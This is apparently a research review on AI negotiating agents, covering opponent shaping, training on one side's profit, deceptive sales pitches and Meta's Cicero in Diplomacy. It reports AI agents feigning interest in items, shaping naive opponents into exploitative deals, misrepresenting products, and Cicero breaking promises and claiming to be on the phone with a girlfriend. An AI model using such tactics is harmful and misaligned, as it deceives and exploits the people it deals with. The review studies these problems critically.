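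The Advantage Alignment agents scored only slightly less than greedy opponents, with 26.2 points to their 30.0. More importantly, opponents did better against these agents by cooperating, averaging 37.1 points when they always cooperated and 30.0 when they were greedy. The ranking was the same in Split No-Comm, where greedy opponents scored 86.5 and those that always cooperated scored 102.7. In one transcript, the agent responds to a greedy request by asking for everything in its next turn, then goes back to sharing once the other player does.

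An opponent that can learn is a harder test because it can keep searching for a weakness. Piche and colleagues froze their Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them, using the same method that had trained agents to fool GPT-OSS-120B. The new agents learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned them a higher reward.

### How reliable the training is

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs in Trust-and-Split failed and produced greedy agents, and the averages in the table include these runs. If the failed runs scored 27.5 against themselves, as ordinary greedy agents do, the other six averaged about 46, which is much closer to full cooperation than the reported average of 41.6.

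Piche and colleagues describe their agents as partly exploiting pure cooperators, with 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1. These averages include the two failed runs, which produced greedy agents. If those two agents did as well against cooperators as ordinary greedy agents do, the other six would have averaged about 43 points and their opponents about 44, so there may have been no exploitation in the successful runs. In Split No-Comm, the same correction leaves a gap of roughly 131 to 114, so the agents probably did exploit cooperators in that game.

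The extra term is clearly responsible for the cooperation, since every run in all three games ended in greedy play when β was set to zero. The agent also played about half of its practice games against an older version of itself, and without these older opponents the Split No-Comm agents became greedy. The researchers compared games that had the same random draws, so that an agent's advantage reflected the players' choices and not luck. Without this comparison, the Trust-and-Split agents learned almost nothing. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games, where it is harder to say what counts as cooperation.

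So far, the method has worked only with models from the Qwen-2.5 family. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model began to produce malformed answers. They hadn't tuned the settings for Olmo, so this may be fixable.

Training also requires both players' scores, because B(t) is the counterparty's advantage. Both scores are easy to get in a simulator but rarely available with real customers. Once trained, the agent doesn't need the scores and sees only what an ordinary player would see.

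### Shaping an opponent for one side's benefit

An agent that can teach others to cooperate may also be able to teach them to accept a bad deal. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) demonstrated this with ShapeLLM, a method for training one language model to influence how another learns.

Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters. They played matches of 20 rounds, and the opponent updated its behaviour after each match to increase its own score. The shaping agent updated only after five matches, to increase its total score across all five. It also saw a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred. It could therefore learn to give up points in an early match if that changed how the opponent played later.

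In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first earns 3 points and the second earns 1. If both swerve, they earn 2 each, and if both go straight, they crash and lose 5 each. Two ordinary learners averaged 2 each, because either could end up as the one who swerved. The shaping agent earned 2.98 and held its opponent to 1.01. Once the opponent expects the shaping agent to go straight, its best move is to swerve, even though that earns it only 1 point.

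The result in the prisoner's dilemma is more worrying. In this version, mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earned 4 and the other player 0. The shaping agent averaged 3.96 points and its opponent 0.10. The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point per round by always defecting, yet it learned to keep cooperating with an agent that almost never did. The shaping agent had cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and slowly stopped almost all of its remaining cooperation.

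The same method produced good outcomes when the incentives favoured them. In a hunting game where both players do best by cooperating but cooperating alone is risky, two ordinary learners averaged 1.30, while a shaping agent and its opponent averaged 3.96 each. In a prisoner's dilemma where the researchers doubled the shaping agent's own reward for mutual cooperation, the opponent averaged 2.86 instead of 1. But when they rewarded the shaping agent for the sum of both scores, it cooperated while its opponent defected. In Trust-and-Split, too, an agent that valued both sides' points equally let the other side exploit it.

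Opponent shaping can therefore support either side of this debate. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one shaping agent against a naive learner, whereas in Piche and colleagues' training both players could shape each other. LOLA had already shown a milder version of this difference, in which the LOLA agent took more of the gains when its opponent was naive. A counterparty is most at risk if it learns from its negotiations without considering why the other side is being generous. The experiments used one very small model and games with two moves, so the effect may not extend far into negotiation in ordinary language.

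### Cooperation without a special training term

A language model with fixed settings doesn't learn between deals, but it can still be shaped within a conversation because it can adapt to what has happened so far, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that this is enough to make an agent exploitable, and that the same weakness can lead two agents to cooperate.

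Their agents were small neural networks, not language models, and played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent received only its own points as a reward. It played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. The agents had to work out during play which kind of opponent they had. The learning agents ended up cooperating with one another.

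Weis and colleagues trace this to a chain of steps that they tested separately. An agent trained against many different strategies learns to identify its opponent and adjust to it. A second agent, trained only against that adaptable one, learns to extort it by behaving so that its best reply is to cooperate on unfair terms. With one of the two training algorithms, the extorting agent earned about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point that mutual cooperation would have earned it. When two extorting agents meet, each pressures the other to cooperate more, and with further training this pressure leads them to cooperate with each other.

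When the researchers told the agents what kind of opponent they faced, or removed the random strategies from training, the agents defected. So the range of opponents may matter as much as the reward formula. In Piche and colleagues' runs with β at zero, the agents also practised against older versions of themselves and still became greedy, which suggests that older versions alone don't provide enough range.

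This supports rewarding an agent only for its principal's result, but it does not remove the concerns about that reward. With the algorithm whose extorting agent earned 1.25 points per round, some pairs of extorting agents moved towards cooperation at first but then defected. None of these agents negotiated in words or dealt with hidden limits. Bergemann and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each trained their negotiators against a single fixed opponent, and varying the opponents would be a fairly easy experiment to add.

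### Counterparties who cannot retaliate

All of this cooperation depends on the counterparty being able to reward or punish the agent later. Someone selling a used sofa to a company's agent will probably never meet it again. In Advantage Alignment, a game with one round has no earlier rounds, so H is zero and the extra term disappears, leaving only an own-side reward.

Counting each message in a single negotiation as a round wouldn't help if price is the only issue, because every message would get its advantage from the same final price. A price that is better than average for one side is worse than average for the other by the same amount, so the product of their advantages is negative whichever side the price favors. The extra term would therefore discourage unusual prices in either direction, regardless of how the seller behaved.

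An agent might still treat a stranger well out of habit, if its training in longer games taught it to start by cooperating. A one-time counterparty would see only this opening behaviour. Piche and colleagues' agents started by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. But in the splitting game that Duque and colleagues used, the agents asked for too much at first and became cooperative only as the rounds went on. Weis and colleagues' agents also began by trying to extort each other.

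Some counterparties can't retaliate even when they deal with an agent repeatedly, because they are too trusting, too dependent on the sale or represented by a weak model. An agent that cooperates conditionally is better for them than a greedy one, but it doesn't guarantee them equal treatment. In Split No-Comm, a player that always cooperated averaged 68.3 points against greedy opponents and 102.7 against Advantage Alignment agents, which took 134 for themselves. Weis and colleagues' agents often defected once they recognised an opponent whose strategy didn't resemble tit-for-tat.

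Retaliation also requires a counterparty to know that the agent has wronged it. Trust-and-Split reveals both hands after every round, so players discover lies at once, but the seller in Liu and colleagues' simulator never learns the buyer's budget. A supplier could trade with a dishonest agent for years and keep cooperating because it believed the prices were fair. In such cases, conditional cooperation would have to be combined with an honesty rule or with records that let the supplier check past claims.

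A developer could also add a fixed welfare weight α to the changing one, making the agent's total weight on the counterparty α + βγH. With no history, only α would remain, so a one-time seller would get the same limited protection as from a fixed weight alone.

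## Does training for one side produce deception and losses for the other?

An own-side reward allows lying, but training on it doesn't necessarily make agents lie more often. Lies also may not be the cause of the counterparty's losses, since a stubborn agent can take just as much money without saying anything false.

### The agents that feigned interest

Some early evidence comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which collected 5,808 text negotiations between pairs of people. Each pair had five to seven books, hats and balls to divide. Both players saw the same objects, but each had private values for them that added up to 10 points. A pair that failed to agree scored nothing.

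The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate these conversations. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too easily, so they tried two ways of making it pursue its own points:

- With reinforcement learning, the agent negotiated against a fixed copy of the imitation model, and training favoured the messages that led to high scores.
- With dialogue rollouts, the agent planned ahead. Before each message it drafted ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each one, and sent the candidate with the best average result.

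The researchers then tested the agents on people and told these participants that their partners were human. The scores below count failed talks as zero.

| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Talks that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both methods outscored the people it played, but it did no better overall than the imitation agent, which had averaged 4.7 points. Harder bargaining therefore gained the agent nothing and lowered the people's average score by 1.6 points. About three-quarters of that drop came from failed talks, since people still averaged 7.1 points in completed deals, compared with 7.6 against the imitation agent.

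Against the imitation model, the same agent scored 8.3 and reached a deal in 94.4% of its negotiations. It often repeated the same demand in different words until the imitation model gave in, whereas many people preferred to walk away with nothing.

The agents also learned a deceptive tactic. In the example Lewis and colleagues give, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. It first offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person agreed, perhaps thinking the agent had made a sacrifice by giving up the books. The agent scored 10 and the person 6.

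No other division had a higher combined score, because each hat was worth 5 points to the agent and only 2 to the person. The deception could only have affected how the points were split. If the person had known that the books were worth nothing to the agent, they might have held out for one of the hats and scored 8.

Lewis and colleagues read dialogues and found "numerous cases" of feigned interest, but they don't report how many there were or how often the imitation agent did the same thing. Their examples show that an agent pursuing its own points can arrive at this tactic, but not whether the goal-based methods made it more common.

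They had reason to expect more deception. The people in their data were generally honest, so an agent that imitates them would rarely send a deceptive message, while an agent that chooses messages by expected score will send one whenever it scores higher. On the other hand, asking for nearly everything at the start is an ordinary opening demand, and it is hard to distinguish from deception without a record of the agent's plan.

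### Untrained models that mislead without profiting

Researchers can only tell whether training increases deception if they know how honest the model was beforehand. Current models are already fairly dishonest bargainers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, before training anything. Two copies of the same model bargained for up to six rounds over a cheap product such as rice or soap, and there was always a price that suited both.

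The researchers varied which side knew the other's reservation price. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with failed talks counted as zero:

| Condition | Seller knows buyer's limit | Buyer knows seller's limit | Seller's share of surplus | Buyer's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Yes | Yes | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| Buyer unaware | Yes | No | 28.7% | 70.1% |
| Seller unaware | No | Yes | 68.2% | 31.8% |
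| Both unaware | No | No | 47.3% | 52.7% |

GPT-5.2 rated honesty on the scale described earlier, where 0 is a lie and 2 is neutral. When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in all five models. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers scored between 0.96 and 1.35 and buyers between 1.45 and 1.81. These scores mostly reflect misleading claims, and outright lies were less common.

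The misleading claims did little to help the informed side. The Sonnet seller kept 47% of the surplus when neither side knew the other's limit, but only 29% when it knew the buyer's. Game theory predicts the opposite, because a seller that knows the buyer can pay $100 should be able to hold out for a price close to that.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious offer and the informed side moved towards it, while the informed side's claims weren't credible enough to shift the price. The results fit the first part of this explanation better than the second. On a similar scale for credulity, the uninformed sides averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, slightly more trusting than neutral. They seem to have believed a fair amount of what they heard without accepting a worse price because of it.

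The results from the untrained models can't show whether lying increases a model's gain in general. When two copies of one model split a surplus and nearly always agree, the model's average gain over both roles has to be close to half, however much it lies. All five models averaged close to half, with average honesty ranging from 1.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 to about 1.36 for the three most honest models.

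GPT-5.2 was also one of the models compared, and it rated itself among those three. The researchers don't report checking its ratings against human ones, so small differences between companies' models deserve little weight.

### Training one side for profit

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using its own side's gain as the reward. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning to save computing time. One version learned to buy from an untrained copy of the model, and another learned to sell to one. In training, the learning side always knew the other's limit.

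They used both GRPO and a related method, CISPO. Once a word's probability has moved a lot within one round of updates, GRPO can stop adjusting it, whereas CISPO keeps adjusting it but caps how much the word counts.

The table compares the trained models with the untrained one on the same products and price limits, under the information condition used in training. It converts price changes to the scale of the $100 item with its $60 surplus.

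| Trained side | Method | Change in average price | Change in trained side's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −$27 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −$28 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +$21 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +$28 | −0.72 |

In all four cases, the price moved in the trained side's favor and that side's honesty score fell. The changes are too large to be chance variation between negotiations. When neither side knew the other's limit, the sellers' honesty scores fell further, by 0.74 with GRPO and 0.85 with CISPO. The CISPO seller is the one described earlier whose average price was just above the buyer's limit.

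Harder bargaining also made more talks fail. The deal rate fell by 13 percentage points for the GRPO seller and 28 for the CISPO seller. The GRPO seller's average gain rose by 31% of the surplus, while the buyer's fell by 51%. The CISPO seller, which became less honest and pushed the price higher, earned its principal less. Its average gain rose by only 18% of the surplus, while the buyer's fell by 66%.

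These averages are less reliable than the price changes. Miceli-Barone and colleagues label them as covering only completed deals, but then the seller would have to gain exactly what the buyer lost, which isn't what they report. The averages presumably include failed talks too. Even so, the fall in the CISPO seller's deal rate would explain a combined loss of about 28% of the surplus, while the reported changes add up to a loss of 48%, so only the direction of the changes is clear.

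A real seller seldom knows exactly what a buyer will pay, so the condition in which neither side knows the other's limit is probably the most realistic. It differs slightly from the condition in which the sellers were trained on their own profit. In this more realistic condition, training reduced the sellers' average gain by 10% of the surplus with GRPO and 28% with CISPO, and made the buyers lose about half the surplus.

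When one model learned both roles, it became more aggressive mainly as a seller. Playing against itself, it raised prices in most conditions, and the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 to 0.43 when neither side knew the other's limit. The buyer's honesty barely changed with GRPO and fell by 0.12 with CISPO.

The paper's main text reports the 14% loss of joint welfare mentioned earlier for the model playing against itself. In the detailed results, however, 14% is the loss when the jointly trained model sells to an untrained buyer, and the loss when it plays itself in the same condition is 8%. Training for both sides' separate profits reduced joint welfare in both cases, but the loss in self-play may have been smaller than 14%.

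### Bland messages and harmful offers

Miceli-Barone and colleagues print only one example of a trained model, and it does not give the impression that these agents are better liars. In it, a buyer with a limit of $6.17 and a seller with a limit of $4.52 are bargaining over a bag of salt.

Before training, both agents write polite messages about finding a fair price. In the first round, the buyer bids $6.17, the full amount the item is worth to it, the seller asks for $5.50, and they trade at $5.84. After self-play training with CISPO, the messages are just as polite. The seller writes that it is "looking for a fair price that benefits both parties" and asks for $7.00. They trade in the next round at $6.50, which leaves the buyer 33 cents worse off than if it had made no deal.

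The judge gave the untrained seller a 2 for honesty and the trained seller a 0, the score for an outright lie about its limit. But the trained seller makes no claim about its limit in its opening message. It may have lied in the second round, which the researchers don't reproduce, or the judge may have treated the $7.00 demand itself as dishonest.

The researchers conclude that the harm comes from the offers, while the language stays bland. If that is true in general, their honesty results are harder to interpret. A seller that asks $95 for an item costing $40 hasn't lied, but a judge that sees both the limits and the offers might still mark it down for dishonesty. Part of the measured fall in honesty could then reflect harder bargaining.

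A side's honesty score can change even when that side isn't trained. When only the buyer was trained, the unchanged seller's honesty scores also fell, by about 0.1 in three of the four comparisons. The seller may have replied differently to a tougher buyer, or the judge may have rated similar statements more harshly in a tougher conversation.

When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the CISPO buyer on raw scores instead of their usual ranks, it kept 87% of its price advantage, but its honesty fell by only 0.18, half as much as with ranks. That buyer, at least, didn't need much of the measured dishonesty to get a lower price. This doesn't hold for both training methods, because with GRPO honesty still fell by 0.30 without ranks, nearly as much as with them.

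Some of the fall probably reflects more false or misleading claims, since untrained models already make them and nothing in the reward discourages them. But the researchers didn't count false statements separately from tough offers, so their results can't show whether lying increased.

Agents can also learn to take more without lying, as Piche and colleagues' greedy agents did in the coin-splitting game.

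### How much of a seller's gain comes from the buyer

Unlike haggling over one price, Tabacof and Joglekar's contracts with many terms can show whether a trained agent creates value beyond the deal itself. The researchers trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers against two OpenAI models, then tested them against two buyers that weren't used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

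Each version of the seller negotiated the same 1,152 cases. The table shows how each party's result changed relative to the untrained seller of the same size, using only cases where both versions closed a deal. Results run from 0 for a party's worst possible contract to 100 for its best. The 95% interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of test cases.

| Size and learning rate | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Change in joint welfare (95% interval) |
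|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion, standard | +2.5 | −1.3 | +1.1 (−0.3 to +2.6) |
| 4.5 billion, standard | +2.4 | 0.0 | +2.4 (+1.2 to +3.7) |
| 12 billion, standard | +6.5 | −5.7 | +0.8 (−0.8 to +2.3) |
| 31 billion, standard | +7.8 | −7.2 | +0.5 (−1.3 to +2.5) |
| 2.3 billion, tripled | +3.4 | −1.1 | +2.3 (+0.4 to +4.2) |
| 4.5 billion, tripled | +8.8 | −5.5 | +3.3 (+1.8 to +4.7) |
| 12 billion, tripled | +7.7 | −4.2 | +3.5 (+1.2 to +5.7) |
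| 31 billion, tripled | +8.0 | −3.9 | +4.2 (+2.3 to +6.0) |
| 2.3 billion, ten times | +10.5 | −10.5 | 0.0 (−1.8 to +2.2) |

As discussed earlier, the two larger sellers took most of their gain from the buyer at the standard rate and about half of it at the tripled rate. At the standard rate, their intervals for joint welfare include zero, so there is no clear sign that they created any value. At the tripled rate, both intervals are above zero.

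Including the smaller models widens the range of outcomes. The 4.5-billion-parameter seller, trained at the standard rate, gained a little with no measurable loss to the buyer. The 2.3-billion-parameter seller, trained at ten times that rate, gained only as much as the buyer lost.

These results do not show that a higher learning rate makes sellers fairer. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and sellers trained again at the same settings might divide the gains differently. The sellers trained at the standard rate also had nearly twice as many training steps as those trained at the tripled rate. The intervals for the two rates overlap slightly, even for the 31-billion model.

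Whether the buyer's loss counts as harm also depends on the baseline. Against the untrained 12-billion-parameter seller, buyers averaged about 65 out of 100 and the seller 53. After standard training, each side averaged about 59. Points on the two sides' scales may not be worth the same, but on this measure the buyer lost an advantage it had only because the seller was soft. At 31 billion parameters, training moved the seller from 54 to 62 and the buyer from about 66 to 58. Someone who thinks an agent should represent its principal would probably call the change at both sizes an improvement. Anyone who considers the buyer's loss a harm would need a reason to treat the soft seller's prices as the right starting point.

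Tabacof and Joglekar found that training made sellers more likely to name specific contract terms in their first message, but they didn't measure honesty. The 31-billion-parameter seller named terms in 26% of negotiations before training and 99.7% after training at the tripled rate. At 12 billion parameters, the share rose from 2.4% to 76.6%. If the buyers had accepted those openings unchanged, the sellers would have scored about 75 out of 100. The final deals gave them about 13 points less.

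An ambitious first proposal is a well-known way to influence a negotiation's outcome, and it doesn't require lying. It can't fully explain the sellers' gains, though, because the 4.5-billion seller gained the most at the tripled rate while naming terms in only 21% of its openings. Nobody has tested how these sellers would do if they had to open as the untrained ones did.

The seller mentioned earlier, which improved mainly against a buyer from the same family as its practice buyers, was trained at ten times the standard rate. When failed talks are counted, it scored 11 points better than the untrained seller against GPT-5.6-Terra and no better against Claude Sonnet 5. In negotiations that ended without a deal, it kept making counteroffers without conceding, much as the 2017 agents repeated their demands.

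### Sales pitches that win customers

Even the lawyers' rules that tolerate bluffing about a price limit forbid deception about the product itself, which is more serious. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for this kind of deception in sales pitches rather than negotiations. A model wrote a pitch from an Amazon description of an electronics product, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two pitches for the same product.

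The researchers trained two models of the same size, Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. The first method trained them to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. The second also trained them to predict what each customer would say about the two pitches. Both methods reinforced whatever wording had won, as an own-side reward does in bargaining. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

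In one example, the untrained model advertised a watch case without mentioning its material. After training with customers' comments, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

GPT-4o then checked each pitch for misrepresentation. The win rate in the table is how often customers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement.

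| Model | Training | Win rate | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

El and Zou summarise the sales results as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3-point advantage had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and the version with the 14.0% rise had a slightly smaller sales advantage.

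The percentages also make small increases look large. With 1,024 products in the test set and one pitch for each, a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27, and Qwen's largest rise is from about 9 to 15. Differences of this size could easily come from chance. The researchers ran the automated check three times and had people validate it, which makes it more trustworthy but doesn't show what a second training run would produce.

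Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, which is some evidence of a real effect. It is weaker evidence that deception won the customers. Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation, 57%, but its sales hardly changed.

The researchers ran the same training on election messages and social media posts, and misleading content rose in most cases there too. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with the same method. Overall, nine of the ten pairings of a model with a type of harmful content showed an increase. Training for approval seems to make misleading content more likely but not inevitable.

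The improvement in persuasion carried over to people. Human participants preferred the pitches from Llama trained with comments in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. They only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, with no money at stake, so this doesn't show how many would have bought a falsely described product.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The evidence is stronger for losses than for deception. In the haggling experiments, training for one side clearly moved money away from an untrained opponent, and in some cases led it to accept deals that left it worse off than no deal. When contracts allowed useful trades, the opponent lost anywhere from nothing to as much as the seller gained. The evidence that training increases deception is consistent in direction, but it rests on small changes in sales pitches and on a bargaining judge that may misclassify tough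 offers as lies.

The trained language models here were all fairly small; the largest had 31 billion parameters. A stronger model might lie more convincingly, or bargain well enough without lying. Most of the counterparties were simulated.

A more basic problem is that, without a version trained on a different reward, these experiments can't tell whether the one-sided goal caused the change or whether any further training would have weakened the model's honesty. A better experiment would start from one model and train separate versions on the same cases with four different rewards:

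1. The principal's gain alone.
2. The principal's gain minus a penalty for false claims.
3. The Nash product.
4. A fixed reward for any deal inside both parties' limits, whatever the price.

The fourth version would be the control, since it learns to negotiate without any incentive to move the price. If false claims increased under the first reward but not the fourth, the one-sided goal would be the likely cause. If they increased under both, the cause would be training itself.

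Each version would need several training runs, perhaps five, because testing one trained model, even in thousands of negotiations, can't show how much results vary between runs. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used up to 192 GPU hours per run. At that rate, 20 runs would take at most 3,840 hours, somewhat more than the roughly 3,000 they estimate for all of their training. A company that plans to sell negotiating agents could afford this.

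The judge should see what each side knew and wrote but not the numerical offers, and people should check a sample of its ratings. Researchers could then count false claims without penalizing an agent for asking a high price. They would also need to record what the counterparty gained in every negotiation, including those that failed, because data from completed deals alone would leave out the losses from driving people away.

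Researchers could measure how much the lies affect the price by stopping a negotiation just after a false claim, replacing the claim with a neutral sentence while keeping the offer the same, and continuing both the original and edited versions many times. If the final prices were nearly the same, a developer could forbid the lies at little cost to the principal. If the agent's price advantage disappeared without the lies, its apparent skill would depend on deception.

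The final tests should include people who keep what they earn. The 2017 agents did very well against a simulated partner that gave in, but much worse against people who could lose patience.

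## Does an honesty rule protect the other side? The case of Cicero

Cicero shows how an honesty rule works in games against real people. Meta entered it in an online Diplomacy league in 2022. It played to win, but its developers tied its messages to the moves it was planning. Its language model is tiny by current standards, but a developer could apply the same rule to an agent today.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. Forces of equal strength block each other, so a player usually needs support from someone else's units to advance. Players often promise this support, but they don't have to keep their word.

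If nobody won outright, the league divided the score in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. Suppose five players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres. The squares add up to 250, so the leader scores 100/250, or 40%, and the second player scores 25.6%. If the leader had taken one more centre from the second player, the leader would have scored 47% and the second player 19%. The scores always add up to 100%, so two allies can gain together only if the others lose.

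Cicero played for itself, so its own score takes the place of the principal's result. The counterparty is whichever player it was writing to.

### From plan to message

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a planner that controls a language model. Cicero produces a message in five steps:

1. It predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversations.
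2. It picks the orders that should give it the best score against those predictions, with a small preference for what a person would do.
3. It combines its own orders with the orders it would like its partner to give. Bakhtin and colleagues call this combination the intent.
4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on messages from 40,408 human games, writes candidate messages to fit the intent.
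5. Filters throw out candidates that make no sense, contradict the intent or would weaken Cicero's position.

Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version.

To predict the other players, the planner assumes that each one wants a good score but also tends to play as people usually do. It gives each player the objective

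U = u − λ · D(π, τ)

Here u is the player's expected score, and π is the set of probabilities with which the player chooses its orders. τ is the set of probabilities that a model of human play gives to the same orders, based on the board and the conversation. D measures how far π is from τ. The higher λ is, the more the player does what people usually do after such a conversation, rather than maximizing its expected score.

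Cicero allows for both kinds of player, which protects it from other people's lies. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England simply agrees, Cicero pulls back its fleet and its armies. If England agrees but asks for concessions that would leave Cicero exposed, Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps the armies on the coast.

For its own orders, written a, Cicero picks whichever has the highest value of

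u(a) + 0.003 · ln τ(a)

The second term is the only part of this formula that pushes Cicero to keep its promises. Suppose that after a promise, the human model gives a 50% chance to the orders that keep it and a 1% chance to the orders that break it. The second term then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × ln 50, or about 0.012. Cicero will break the promise if doing so adds more than 1.2 percentage points to its expected score, and taking one centre from an ally added 7 points in the scoring example.

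Cicero also picks the orders for its partner that would be best for itself, considering only those the partner is reasonably likely to give. Meta emphasises in its public description that these plans are often "mutually beneficial", and orders that help the partner are indeed more likely to be considered. But Cicero can also consider orders because people tend to agree to them after such a conversation, even if agreeing is a mistake. Cicero's objective doesn't include any other player's score, so its goal is one-sided even though it has an honesty constraint.

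### Where the honesty comes from

People lie in Diplomacy, and a model that imitates them could learn to lie too. Suppose a player writes "I'll leave Norway alone" and then attacks Norway. If the training data paired that message with the attack, the model would learn that these words go with a plan to attack. Cicero's developers instead used another model to label each message with the orders that its words implied. That model would label the false promise with a peaceful move.

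Cicero's developers trained the labelling model on data from which they had removed the 5% of turns most likely to contain lies. They identified these turns by estimating how likely the other player was to write something like "you lied to me last turn" afterwards. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) reports that removing the suspected lies raised the share of correct labels from 93% to 97% in a test of 194 messages.

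During play, Cicero's half of the intent is always the move it currently plans to make, so the planner never instructs the language model to lie. Expert players checked unfiltered messages from 126 situations and judged that 93% fitted the plan, compared with 83% when the model wrote without intents.

The intent reliably reflects Cicero's plans only for the current turn. To save time, the developers filled in the orders for later turns with a model that imitates people. A promise about next year therefore isn't based on a plan that Cicero has chosen to carry out.

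One filter drops any candidate message that would make Cicero's planned move look noticeably less likely to someone reading the conversation. Experts found that 20 of 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero contradicted its plan. The filter would have caught 13 of them, but it would also have dropped about a quarter of the acceptable messages. If the final version made mistakes at the same rate, just under 1% of the messages it sent would have contradicted its plan, or a little over one per game, though this estimate is rough because the sample is small.

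Another filter protects Cicero's secrets. When the choice of message could make a large difference, the filter estimates how each of eight candidate messages would change the recipient's behaviour, then drops the three that would be worst for Cicero. In the supplement, the developers compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player shouldn't announce that they will play rock.

When Cicero is about to attack the player it is writing to, the first filter tends to block a false denial and the second tends to block a warning. A vague or friendly message about something else can pass both.

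### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. It averaged 25.8% of the score, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

Seven equal players would each average 14.3%, so Cicero's opponents lost an average of about two percentage points. This is weak evidence about the honesty rule, because any strong player takes points from the others. A better test would compare the players who relied on Cicero's promises with those who ignored them, but the published averages don't separate the two groups.

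The high score doesn't show that honesty helps a player win, either. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, told Vice that Cicero did better when it didn't lie, even if that meant telling a player it was about to attack. He may be right, but he gave no figures. In the developers' simulations against bots that imitated people, versions of Cicero without intents or filters did at least as well, because they sent more messages. The bots responded to the number of friendly messages and apparently not to their content, so they couldn't punish a liar as a person might.

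Cicero may not have needed to communicate well to win. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) removed some of its ability to communicate and found that it still won. In new games against people, it won nearly every time, even against top players. The researchers dispute the common view that Cicero had mastered communication in the game. Their result also weakens the claim that Cicero's victories show how well deception works, because if an agent can win with less communication, its victories are poor evidence for any particular way of communicating.

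### The broken promises

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In *AI Deception* (2023, published in *Patterns* in 2024), Park and colleagues examined transcripts of Cicero's games and called it "an expert liar". They give four main examples.

In the first example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

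In another game as France, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. In the last example, a technical failure had taken Cicero offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

A message can be false when an agent sends it, become false when the plan changes, or mislead because it leaves something out. The table shows which of these apply to each of the four examples.

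| What Cicero told the other player | False when sent? | Overtaken by a new plan? | Misleading by omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would defend England in the North Sea | Probably | Possibly | Yes |
| It would keep troops out of an agreed area | Unclear | Probably | Yes, unless it told England of the change |
| It wouldn't attack Russia | Unclear | Probably | Yes, unless it warned Russia |
| It was on the phone with its girlfriend | Yes | No | Yes, it hid that it was a program |

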